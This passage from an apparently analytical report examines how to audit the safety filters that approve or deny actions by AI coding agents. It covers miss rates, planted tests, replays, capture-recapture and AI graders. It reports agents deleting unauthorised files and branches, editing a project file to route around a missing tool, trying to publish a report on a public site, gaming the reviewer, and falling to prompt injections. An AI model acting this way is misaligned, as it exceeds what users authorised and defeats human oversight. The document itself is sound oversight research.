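The end-to-end miss rate was 81.0%, or 115 of 142 harmful actions, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4% that allows for several actions coming from the same prompt. Of the 115 misses, 51 never reached the filter. Coverage was therefore 91 of the 142 harmful actions, or 64%, and the filter missed 70.3% of those 91. The formula for the end-to-end miss rate gives the same total: 1 − 0.64 × (1 − 0.703) = 0.81.

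Of the 51 uncovered misses, 49 came from the requests to delete stored files. When the agent couldn't find the program it expected to use, it often edited a file in the project that listed the stored items. Claude Code lets such edits through because users can review them in version control. Ji and colleagues point out that this is less reassuring when a project file controls a live system, as it does in many tools for managing servers. Their test can't show how often this happens in practice, because they put those files in the project themselves.

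The branch deletions didn't have this problem. The agent made them using only `git` commands, which the classifier judged, but the classifier still allowed 17 of the 22 harmful ones.

Another AI model, Claude Opus, labelled each action using the full conversation and the list of authorised items. One person checked 50 of the 253 labels and disagreed with six. Ji and colleagues calculate that reversing those six would change the miss rate from 81.0% to 79.6%. This is a weak check, because no person reviewed the other 203 labels. If people disputed those at the same 12% rate, about 30 labels in total would be in doubt. Even if correcting all 30 favoured the filter as much as possible, the miss rate would still be about 69%, so labelling errors are unlikely to explain the result.

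The 81.0% and the 17% that Anthropic measured on its 52 overeager actions could both be accurate, because they come from very different sets of actions. Anthropic's figure also describes the classifier's verdicts, so 70.3% is the closer comparison. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items side by side, and telling them apart can take facts that the classifier doesn't receive, such as the output of a command that lists each job's owner. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real work, and someone had already denied or flagged each of them, so they were probably more conspicuous. Ji and colleagues don't claim to have found a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

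The results suggest that the classifier reacts more to the breadth of a command than to whether the user authorised its target. It missed 94% of the harmful actions when the prompt named a single item and 78% when the prompt covered the widest range. The printed intervals for these two rates overlap (83–100% and 66–89%), although the paper says they don't, and the pattern is much less clear within each type of task. Auditors still have reason to sample narrow, ordinary-looking deletions as well as mass deletions, which are easy to search for.

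The test has one run per prompt and describes the classifier as it was in April 2026. Anthropic has since given it more context.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Invented tasks can't show how much harm occurs in ordinary use, so Anthropic looked for harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the severity of the harm in each session from 0 to 10. A harmless change to a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, again from 0 to 10, so that Anthropic could separate the agent's mistakes from damage the user had requested.

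Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Among flagged sessions in auto mode, the share was 2.4%, and it was lower than with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This is useful evidence because the harm was real. The 2.4% is the share of flagged auto mode sessions that ended in serious harm, not a miss rate or the share of all auto mode sessions, so comparing the two modes also requires knowing how often the pipeline flags each. Suppose it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. Then about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions contained serious harm, and manual approval was slightly safer. Manual approval comes out safer whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. This could happen if blocked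 attempts raise flags, because the flagged auto mode group would then include many sessions in which the filter had prevented the harm. Anthropic doesn't report what raises a flag or how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

Auto mode was still optional, so users also chose their own mode. Developers might have kept manual approval on when working on a production database, and manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if both approval methods were equally good. Users who agree to share their data may also differ from those who refuse. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or report any check of its grades against human judgments.

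An auditor with access to the same data could improve the comparison by reporting how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each mode and reviewing a random sample of the unflagged ones. The review would take a lot of work. If a random sample of 300 unflagged sessions from one mode contained no serious harm, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1% for the share of that mode's unflagged sessions that were seriously harmful. In the example with 10,000 manual sessions, that would allow up to 99 harmful sessions among the 9,900 unflagged ones, compared with 6 among the flagged ones.

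### Planted tests

In a planted test, the auditor gives the filter a case with a known answer. The auditor can add a harmful action to a recorded session, send the edited session to the filter and record the verdict, all without running the action.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which Apollo, an AI safety company, inserted failures of varying severity into real coding sessions. Apollo's article gives no miss rates, but Anthropic's announcement does. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

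Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The held-out results matter more, because a developer can improve a score on known attacks without making the filter better at recognising new ones. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the held-out set. If that rate also started at 12%, the changes imply a new rate of about 8% (half of 12%, plus 2% of the other 88%).

OpenAI's synthetic cases were also planted tests. Auto-review caught 90.3% of the overeager actions and 99.3% of the prompt injections in three categories. Trębacz and colleagues report that it caught 96.1% of the sessions in another test, MonitoringBench. That test counted a session as caught if Auto-review would have denied any action in it, so wrongly denying a harmless step could count as a success.

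Harm often takes several steps, so the number of misses an auditor counts can depend on whether they score each action or the whole sequence. Apollo asks whether a filter should intervene when an agent introduces a risky change or only when the agent executes or publishes it. Suppose an agent writes a script that uploads passwords, then tries to run it. A filter that allows the first step and denies the second has prevented the harm, but an auditor who scores each action separately may count one miss and one catch. The policy should specify which step the filter has to stop.

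As with other test sets, neither company's results give a miss rate for real traffic. An auditor can't match the planted cases to real harmful actions without first finding those actions.

All the planted cases in these tests also reach the filter, but some real harmful actions may not. If 40% of harmful actions took place inside the sandbox and never reached Auto-review, and it caught 90.3% of the rest, the end-to-end miss rate would be 1 − 0.6 × 0.903, or 46%.

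In other tests, the attack succeeds only if it first deceives the agent. In a commissioned test, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times against each Claude model tested, and none succeeded in auto mode. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, or about 2 in 2,160. The agents resisted nearly every attack without help, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop and the test is weak evidence of its miss rate.

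The same test was more informative about Codex. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, 19.03% of attacks succeeded in full-access mode and 5.83% with Auto-review on. Auto-review therefore prevented about 69% of the successes, far less than the 99.3% in OpenAI's own injection test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts completed attacks and the other counts verdicts on single requests. Anthropic also paid for this test of a competitor's product, and it notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before. But the gap illustrates how much the choice of planted cases affects the result. OpenAI's own red-teaming also found that Auto-review can sometimes be misled into approving commands.

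Planted tests are better for comparisons than for estimating rates. If a filter used to deny 90 of 100 planted harmful cases and now denies only 75 of the same cases, something has probably changed for the worse. An auditor can also plant harmful approvals in the log to test whether the audit finds them. If reviewers or a scanning program find only 20 of 50, they are probably missing many real ones too.

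### Judging an action by its effects

An auditor can count a miss only after someone has recognised the action as harmful, and the text of a command may not show the harm. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, a standard command for this. What it deletes depends on a project file called the Makefile. The same command deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and the repository's entire history in another.

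A filter that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two cases. A reviewer who reads only the command will probably approve it too, and the audit will record the filter's miss as a correct approval.

Wu and colleagues built a system, Caper, that runs each command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which sits in a container with no network access.
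2. It runs the command there and records changes to files, attempted connections, output and reads of passwords or other protected data.
3. A model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request.
4. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

The test used 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

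| | Harmful command denied | Safe twin denied | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, with a substitute model | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| Caper | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

Auto mode denied the harmful commands exactly as often as the harmless ones, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between them. This isn't a fair measure of Anthropic's product, because Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier's usual model with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used an agent from a third company. But a better model with the same input would have the same difficulty distinguishing the commands, unless the agent happened to display the tool's code in a command the classifier could see.

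Caper's approving model denied 61.8% of the safe twins when it received the full conversation but no report of effects. It denied the same share when a model predicted the effects from the command and the project's files, although this reduced harm to 3.9% of dangerous tasks. When it received the observed effects, it denied 1.0% of the safe twins. An auditor should therefore prefer a record of what happened to a reviewer's guess about what a command would do.

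Guessing effects from the text can also make harmless actions look harmful. Wu and colleagues checked the automatic labels in SABER, an existing test of coding agents. The labeling program had counted a search for the word "scp" as a use of `scp`, which copies files to other computers, and writing a script as running it. Correcting such errors lowered the measured share of harmful outcomes for every system. For auto mode, it fell from 16.0% to 14.8%.

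After deployment, an auditor can look for harm in the changes to the project's files, the code server's list of deletions or the network's record of uploads. If these records don't exist but the log preserved a copy of the workspace, the auditor may be able to rerun the command in isolation on that copy. Storing a summary of the command's effects with every decision would be easier. Caper's reports had a median size of 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record, and its sandbox added about half a second to each allowed command.

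Records of effects have gaps too. A command can install something that does damage a week later, and a tool may behave differently on a second run. An auditor using an isolated copy can see that a program tried to contact a server, but not how the server would have responded.

### Estimating the harms that nobody found

Suppose users report 30 harmful actions that the filter allowed last month. A scan of the effects in the logs then finds 40, including 12 that users also reported. That makes 30 + 40 − 12 = 58 different harmful actions. An auditor can use the overlap to estimate how many more both methods missed.

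The scan found 12 of the 30 actions that users reported, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the harmful actions, then its 40 finds imply a total of 40/0.4 = 100. In general,

estimated total = (found by the first source × found by the second) ÷ found by both

| | Found by the scan | Not found by the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by users | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not reported | 28 | **42 (estimated)** | 70 |
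| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

About 42 harmful actions therefore remain unseen. This method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists developed it to estimate the size of animal populations. With small numbers the simple formula is somewhat biased, so *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that compares two disease registers, uses a version by Chapman:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of harmful actions that each source found, and m is the number that both found. If n₁ = 30, n₂ = 40 and m = 12, the formula gives an estimated total of 97, with a 95% interval of about 65 to 129. The auditor already knows of 58 (30 + 40 − 12), so about 7 to 71 could still be unseen.

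Boender, Op de Coul and colleagues (2020), in *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, used the method on two national registers. One had 213 cases, the other had 142, and 107 were in both. The registers together held 248 cases, and the estimated total was 282. Boender and colleagues list four conditions for the estimate to be adequate, which apply to an audit as follows:

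- Both sources cover the same population, such as every action by the company's agents in October.
- The auditor can reliably tell when a report and a scan result refer to the same action.
- The sources are independent, so a user's report doesn't make the scan any more or less likely to find the action.
- Every harmful action has the same chance of appearing in a given source.

Poor matching can seriously distort the result. If the auditor failed to recognise 4 of the 12 shared actions, the simple estimate would rise from 100 to 150. The auditor also has to confirm that each reported action was harmful. If 5 of the 18 reports with no match in the scan were false alarms, the estimate would fall from 100 to 83.

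Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Users and a scan can both easily notice a deleted database, but both may miss a small data leak. The following invented month has the same 30 reports, 40 scan results and 12 matches, but the true total is 140.

| | True number | Reported by users | Found by the scan | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous harms | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Quiet harms | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
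| All harms | 140 | 30 | 40 | 12 |

Here 82 harmful actions are unseen, nearly twice the simple estimate of 42. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the correct totals, 40 and 100. An auditor should therefore group harms by type or visibility when there are enough of them. With only two quiet harms in common, though, the estimate for that row would be very imprecise. The estimated total would also be too low if two automated detectors made the same errors.

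Sources can also overlap less than chance would predict, which makes the estimate too high. This might happen if users mostly report harm from sessions they watched, while the security team scans overnight sessions. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of similar studies in medicine, recommends at least three sources because an auditor can't assess the dependence between two without a third. For a coding agent, the third could be a random sample of deletions from the code server. But if some kind of harm can't appear in any of the sources, comparing them won't reveal it.

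To turn the total into a miss rate, the auditor also needs the number of harmful actions that the filter denied. If it correctly denied 420 in the same month, the miss rate would be 12% counting only the 58 known misses, 19% with the estimated 100, and 25% with 140. If the reports and the scan also cover actions that never reached the filter, the result is an end-to-end miss rate.

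## How can an audit find harmless actions that were denied?

The miss rates at the end of the last section depend on the assumption that 420 denials were correct. An auditor has to check that assumption too, which is difficult because nobody can observe what a denied action would have done. If the filter lets the agent delete old branches, by contrast, the auditor can find out a month later whether anyone needed them.

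A user who is watching will often notice a wrongful denial, but many sessions run unattended. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's product blog, describes an engineer who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests in the morning. If the filter had wrongly denied an action overnight and the agent had found another way to do the task, he would probably never have known.

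### Why most denials can be wrong

Harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a filter that rarely denies them can be wrong in most of its denials. If f is the wrongful-denial rate, m the miss rate and b the base rate,

share of denials that are wrong = f(1 − b) ÷ [f(1 − b) + (1 − m)b]

With the rates from Anthropic's launch tests (f = 0.4% and m = 17%), the share falls steeply as harm becomes more common:

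| Harmful actions in 10,000 | Correct denials | Wrong denials | Share of denials that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 98% |
| 10 | 8 | 40 | 83% |
| 48 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 32% |

A share of 83% may be acceptable. Stopping 8 harmful actions may justify 40 needless denials if each needless denial causes little disruption. Claude Code's fast check alone would do far worse, with about 850 wrong denials for every 9 correct ones.

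Vorwerck reports that 10% of sessions at Gusto include a denial, citing Gusto's own analysis of its transcripts. Wrongful denials alone could account for that figure. If every action were harmless and the filter wrongly denied 0.4% of them independently, a session with 26 reviewed actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial. One Gusto engineer says that when auto mode stopped him, "it made sense and explained why". This is slightly better evidence that the denials were justified, but it is one user's impression in an article by the vendor.

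### Why recovery doesn't show that a denial was right

Claude Code and Codex can both continue after a denial, and Claude Code switches to manual approval only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic says that a wrongful denial therefore makes the agent retry only once. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

Frequent recovery after denials means that they disrupt work less, but it is little evidence that the denials were right or wrong. A capable agent can often find another way to do something, whether or not the first way was dangerous. In the example with 8 correct and 40 wrongful denials, if the agent recovers after 60% of both the correct and the wrongful denials, 24 of the roughly 29 recoveries will follow wrongful ones. Recovery would be informative only if it were more common after one kind of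 denial than the other, and an auditor needs reference labels to check whether it is.

An agent can finish a task after a wrong denial but do worse work. Suppose the filter wrongly stops an agent from installing a testing tool, and the agent hands in its code untested. The log shows one denial followed by a finished task. Some apparent recoveries may be workarounds, which is why OpenAI also monitors for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer.

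Anthropic describes a denial that was almost certainly right. An upload to an internal drive had failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The denial looks right because of where the report would have gone, not because of how Claude behaved afterwards.

### Four ways to check denials

| Method | What it shows | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| People review a random sample of denials | Whether each denial followed the policy | Reviewers have only the record, and can repeat the filter's mistakes |
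| The auditor counts appeals and overrides | Which denials somebody contested successfully | Many people never contest a wrong denial |
| The filter releases a few denied actions at random | What actually happens | Only actions with tolerable harm qualify |
| The auditor replays the action in an isolated copy | What the action would have changed | The copy may differ from the real system, and the replay doesn't settle permission |

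The two most informative public audits of denials come from health insurance and unemployment benefits, and both relied on people reading case files.

### Medicare Advantage: a random sample

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage, and they can require approval before a treatment (prior authorisation). The watchdog of the US health department audited their denials in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022). It worked as follows:

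1. Fifteen of the largest insurers listed every denial they had issued from 1 to 7 June 2019, a total of 282,830.
2. The investigators drew a stratified random sample of 250 prior-authorisation denials and 250 refusals to pay for care already given. They excluded 70 cases that weren't real coverage decisions or fell outside the study, such as duplicate claims.
3. Experts in medical billing and coverage rules checked each remaining case file.
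4. In 162 cases that turned on medical need, a physician read the records. If the physician considered the treatment necessary, or was unsure, a panel of three physicians had to reach a consensus.

| | Denials reviewed | Share that met the coverage rules | 95% interval | Estimated number that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 247 | 13.3% | 8.9–19.3% | 1,631 of 12,273 |
| Payment | 183 | 18.1% | 11.7–26.8% | 28,949 of 160,378 |

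The interval for payment denials is wide partly because the investigators sampled a smaller share of cases from large insurers to reduce their paperwork. The largest insurer contributed only 31 eligible payment denials, so each one represented about 2,150 others.

The procedure probably slightly favours the insurers. A physician who was confident that a treatment was unnecessary could settle the case alone, but a finding that it was necessary needed the panel's agreement. The panel could therefore correct mistakes that counted against an insurer, but not most of those in its favour.

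The policy was also unclear in places. One insurer refused a CT scan because its own criteria required an X-ray first. Medicare's rule for CT scans has no such requirement, but the official guidance on insurers' own criteria was too vague for the investigators to say whether the refusal was allowed. The 13% is therefore the share of denied requests that traditional Medicare would probably have approved, rather than a count of proven violations.

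AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that insurers had approved 95% of prior-authorisation requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). This is true and consistent with the audit. If 5% of requests are denied and 13% of those denials are wrong, about 0.7% of all requests are wrongly denied. Insurers prefer to quote rates over all requests, but a patient who has been denied will care more about the 13%.

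Insurers' clinical staff reviewed the prior-authorisation requests, and most of the wrongful payment denials in the sample came from human error or badly programmed claims software, so the audit doesn't give an error rate for automated decisions. Software errors can affect more cases than human ones, though. One insurer's system picked the wrong tax number for a physical therapist's claim and treated the provider as out of network. The insurer said the same fault might have affected 163 other requests.

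### Michigan: every uncontested case

Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to detect benefit fraud. Between October 2013 and August 2015, many of its fraud findings took effect without any human decision. These findings were accusations that carried penalties rather than denials of requests, but in both cases an auditor has to determine how many decisions were wrong.

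Michigan's unemployment agency eventually re-examined every case from that period in which the accused person had not appealed, so the results have no sampling error. The final figures are in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
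| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings and set out to refund $20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). Seven months earlier, the Associated Press (2017) had reported a 93% error rate among the first 22,427 automated cases reviewed. If those all belong to the 40,195 automated cases, the agency reversed only about 75% of the rest. The first batch evidently wasn't a random sample, and applying its error rate to the remaining cases would have overestimated their errors considerably.

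Many of the errors arose because the agency averaged a worker's wages over a whole quarter. It had done this in 72% of the reversals in an interim count of cases that staff had also handled, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). For example, someone might earn $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lose the job and then claim benefits. Averaged over 13 weeks, those wages come to $600 a week, so the person would appear to have hidden $600 of income in every week of the claim.

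Investigators may well have caught some errors, but the gap between 85% and 44% may also reflect differences in the cases that reached them. The agency later withdrew almost half of the findings even when investigators were involved.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received too much money but had not intended fraud. The audit would therefore have found a much lower error rate if it had checked whether claimants were overpaid instead of whether they committed fraud. The agency was also reviewing its own past findings, and its announcement doesn't mention blind or second readings.

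Neither audit examined approvals. They show how often the denials or accusations were wrong, but they give no miss rate.

### Appeals and overrides

Appeals are easy to count, but they can make wrongful denials look either more or less common than they are. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials that patients and doctors appealed in 2014–2016. In its later random sample of denials from 2019, 13% to 18% of the denied requests met the rules. The years differ, but much of the gap probably arises because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

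Although the success rate of appeals overstates the share of denials that are wrong, the number of successful appeals understates it. In the 2019 sample, 13.3% of denied prior-authorisation requests met the rules, but only about a fifth of those (2.8% of all the denials) had been reversed within three months, mostly after an appeal. In Michigan, about 93% of the fraud findings from the period were not appealed.

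Two newer reviews by the inspector general, from June 2026, depend heavily on appeals. They cover decisions by the 19 largest Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. According to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026), the insurers denied 65% of requests for long-term care hospitals and overturned 36% of those denials on appeal. For rehabilitation facilities, they denied 54% of requests and overturned 43% of those denials on appeal. The investigators said they could not determine from these data how many denials were inappropriate.

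*Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that insurers denied 12% of requests for nursing facilities. Patients appealed 18% of those denials and won 95% of the appeals. The share of all denials that were wrong could be about 17%, if every unappealed denial was right, or 95%, if unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones. The newsletter, a fierce critic of the insurers, leans towards the higher figure, but an auditor would have to review a random sample of the unappealed denials to find out. Even a successful appeal doesn't prove the denial was wrong, because it may rest on medical evidence the insurer didn't have at first.

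These reviews compare insurers and types of care, so they don't isolate decisions by software. Medicare is now testing AI in prior authorisation. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients call the trial "horrendous" and full of red tape, while officials say prior authorisation can reduce fraud and costs. The complaints are a good reason to audit the system, but they can't be used to calculate its error rate.

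Overrides in coding agents have a similar bias, as well as some technical ones. A Codex user has to open a list of recent denials and pick one to retry. The list holds only the last ten per conversation, so earlier denials may be gone by the time a user returns to a long session. Codex also tells the reviewer that the user has approved the action, so the retry isn't an independent second opinion. In Claude Code, some denials, such as those for sending secrets outside the company, can't be overridden in auto mode. Users have to switch modes or run the command themselves, so an auditor who counts only overrides in auto mode will miss these disagreements.

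### Releasing a few denied actions

Letting a few denied actions through is the most direct way to learn what they would have done. Payments suit this method because a bank can cap the loss, and customers have a strong incentive to report payments they didn't make. Suppose a filter blocks 50,000 card payments under $50 in a month, and the bank releases a random 1% of them. If customers dispute 150 of the 500 released payments, about 70% of the blocks were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 74%. Fraud losses from the test would be at most $7,500.

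The result applies only to payments under $50, and the bank counts any fraud that customers overlook as a harmless payment. The bank also has to wait some weeks for customers to dispute payments.

Few of a coding filter's denials are safe to release at random. Releasing even 1% of denied database deletions, for example, would be too dangerous. An auditor could perhaps release actions that affect only a disposable test environment, but those are the denials that matter least. The random draw should also happen once per request, with the result applied to every retry. If each attempt had a new 1% chance of release, an agent that retried up to 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through.

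### Replays and paired tests

Replaying a denied action in an isolated copy avoids most of this danger. Replaying the branch deletion in a copy of the repository from that day would show which branches the command would have removed and whether they held work that existed nowhere else. But the auditor couldn't learn from the replay whether the user had authorised the deletion.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that keeps an operation fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, an employee may issue a refund while she holds a valid delegation, but not after it is withdrawn. The money moves the same way in both cases, so replaying the operation would give identical results.

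The test has 50 scenarios, each with two lawful and two forbidden versions. Three annotators with security experience independently labeled all 200 versions and agreed unanimously on 186. When a filter allowed a request, the operation ran in a local environment, and separate programs checked the resulting balances, files or signatures. The results below cover six of the eight filters on the 160 versions reserved for testing.

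| Filter | Lawful requests allowed (of 80) | Forbidden requests allowed (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, with reasoning | 80 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 80 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 69 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65 | 6 |
| Nemotron | 76 | 58 |
| Qwen3Guard | 80 | 72 |

A test with only forbidden requests would have ranked Qwen3.5-9B well ahead of Granite Guardian without revealing that Qwen3.5-9B also denied 15 of the 80 lawful requests. Qwen3Guard allowed nearly everything because it screens for harmful content, and a forbidden refund is worded much like a permitted one.

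A perfect score did not carry over to other material. Jing and colleagues also collected 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control programs, which compute the correct answer from formal rules. GPT-OSS Safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 lawful requests in this set (23%), while Qwen3.5-27B wrongly denied only 10. In one case, GPT-OSS Safeguard refused to let a user named Diana view an expense claim she had submitted. The rules gave her access indirectly, because submitters could edit claims and editors could view them.

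Some requests were blocked because the program couldn't read the model's answer, not because the model denied them. In one run, Qwen3.5-9B had to give its verdict in a structured format with supporting evidence. None of the 80 forbidden requests went through, but 58 of them were blocked for this reason, and only 10 of the 80 lawful requests succeeded. After Jing and colleagues forced the output into a valid format, 71 lawful requests succeeded and still no forbidden ones did. In three later runs with more random sampling, the same setup let through six, zero and three forbidden requests.

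An auditor can build similar pairs from a log. For the denied branch deletion, one version of the user's message could say "delete the merged branches on the server" and the other "clean up old branches". If the filter denies both, it is probably reacting to the command and ignoring the permission. Like other planted tests, these pairs don't measure the wrongful-denial rate in real traffic. The published scenarios are also tidier than most coding sessions, since each includes a written policy and explicit evidence. The filters tested are not the ones in Claude Code or Codex.

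Jing and colleagues also measured the effect of requiring a second model's approval. On the 1,215 requests, Qwen3.5-27B alone made one incorrect approval. Adding GPT-OSS Safeguard removed that error but blocked another 171 lawful requests, so the second reviewer would be worth having only if one incorrect approval did more damage than blocking 171 lawful requests. More than a third of these requests were forbidden. If only one in 1,000 were forbidden and the error rates stayed the same, an incorrect approval would have to do about 100,000 times as much damage as a blocked lawful request to justify the second reviewer. The exact ratio is uncertain because it rests on a single error, but a second reviewer becomes harder to justify as harmful requests become rarer.

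## Can an AI model do the reviewing?

Checking for rare harms can require a sample of 30,000 approvals, which one person would need more than a year to review carefully. An auditor can instead have a grader, an AI model that judges logged decisions, do most of the reading. Researchers who test agents already use AI judges. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, attributes the switch from human to model judges to cost, and notes that one run can last hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before it.

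Like filters, graders can raise more false alarms than correct flags when harm is rare. An auditor can correct for this only by measuring the grader's errors against human labels. How much human work a grader saves therefore depends on its accuracy and on how common the harm is.

### A grading pipeline

A typical pipeline has four steps:

1. The auditor selects the decisions to grade, which can be the whole log, and settles whatever an ordinary program can check.
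2. The grader receives the policy in force at the time, the user's instructions and the record of the action, but not the filter's verdict.
3. The grader returns a verdict in a fixed format and cites the lines of the record that support it.
4. People label a random subsample without seeing the grader's verdicts, and the auditor compares the two sets of labels.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026), a program looks for violations that show up directly in tool arguments, results or changed files, and a model judges only what needs interpretation. The model doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Programs often catch details that models miss. In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), the two kinds of check rarely disagreed, but when they did, the model had usually called a run safe even though a program had detected a harmful change, such as a leaked document. Fixed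 rules in *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found every violation in a re-labeled sample of 50 runs.

The grader also reads text that an attacker may have written. *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) therefore instructs the grader to treat the surrounding material only as evidence, not as new instructions. This may not stop every attack. The grader also judges separately whether the agent had permission and whether the action was unsafe in itself. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses two scales from 1 to 10, one for how far the agent exceeded its authority and one for how serious the consequences were. Separate scores let an auditor change the threshold later without grading the log again.

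A grader can also spot a fault and have nowhere to record it. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's food-ordering agent on generated conversations. The grader's form had three categories: intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 conversations, the grader noted a suspected bug 125 times. Of these notes, 114 described faults in the shopping cart or order confirmation, and all but one of those counted against "brand voice". None of the notes blocked anything, because the program that passed or failed each conversation didn't read the grader's scores. In a batch of 100 conversations where people found 23 defects, that program flagged none. Planting a few known faults would have exposed both the missing category and the unread scores.

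To check its grader, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had three experts label 100 transcripts using the same information as the grader, without seeing its verdicts. This measures how well the grader judges the information it is given. An audit also needs labels based on the full record, because if the grader's input leaves out a fact that reveals harm, experts who see only that input could miss the harm too.

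### Correcting the flagged rate

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful decisions that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless decisions that it leaves unflagged. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged rate mixes correct flags with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

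Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader flags 3% of the approvals in a log. If its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 98%, the true rate is 0.01/0.78, or about 1.3%, and roughly two thirds of the flags are false alarms.

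| Specificity | Estimated true rate (3% flagged, sensitivity 80%) |
|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5% |
| 98% | 1.3% |
| 97% | 0 |
| 96% | −1.3%, which is impossible |

A one-point error in specificity can therefore double the estimate or reduce it to zero. An error in sensitivity matters much less here. If sensitivity were 70% instead of 80%, the estimate would be 1.5%. Measuring specificity to within a point takes many human labels. Even with 1,000 human-labeled harmless decisions, the margin of error is still about 0.9 points either way.

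*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction on reviews of scientific papers, where a model judged whether two review comments were similar. The model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (87%) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (97%), so the researchers set the estimate to zero whenever the model flagged less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, which was its false positive rate. Three errors in 94 are compatible with a specificity anywhere from 91% to 99%, and the study's intervals allow for this uncertainty. Anthropic reported neither sensitivity nor specificity for its model-graded harm rates for flagged sessions, so nobody outside the company can correct them.

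### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines grades for everything with human labels for a random part. The grader judges the whole log, people label a random sample of it, and the auditor uses the average difference between them to correct the grader's rate:

estimate = share of the log that the grader flags + average of (human label − grader's label) in the sample

A label is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Say the grader flags 3% of 100,000 approvals, and people label a random 1,000 of them.

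| | Grader flags | Grader clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Harmless | 20 | 967 | 987 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

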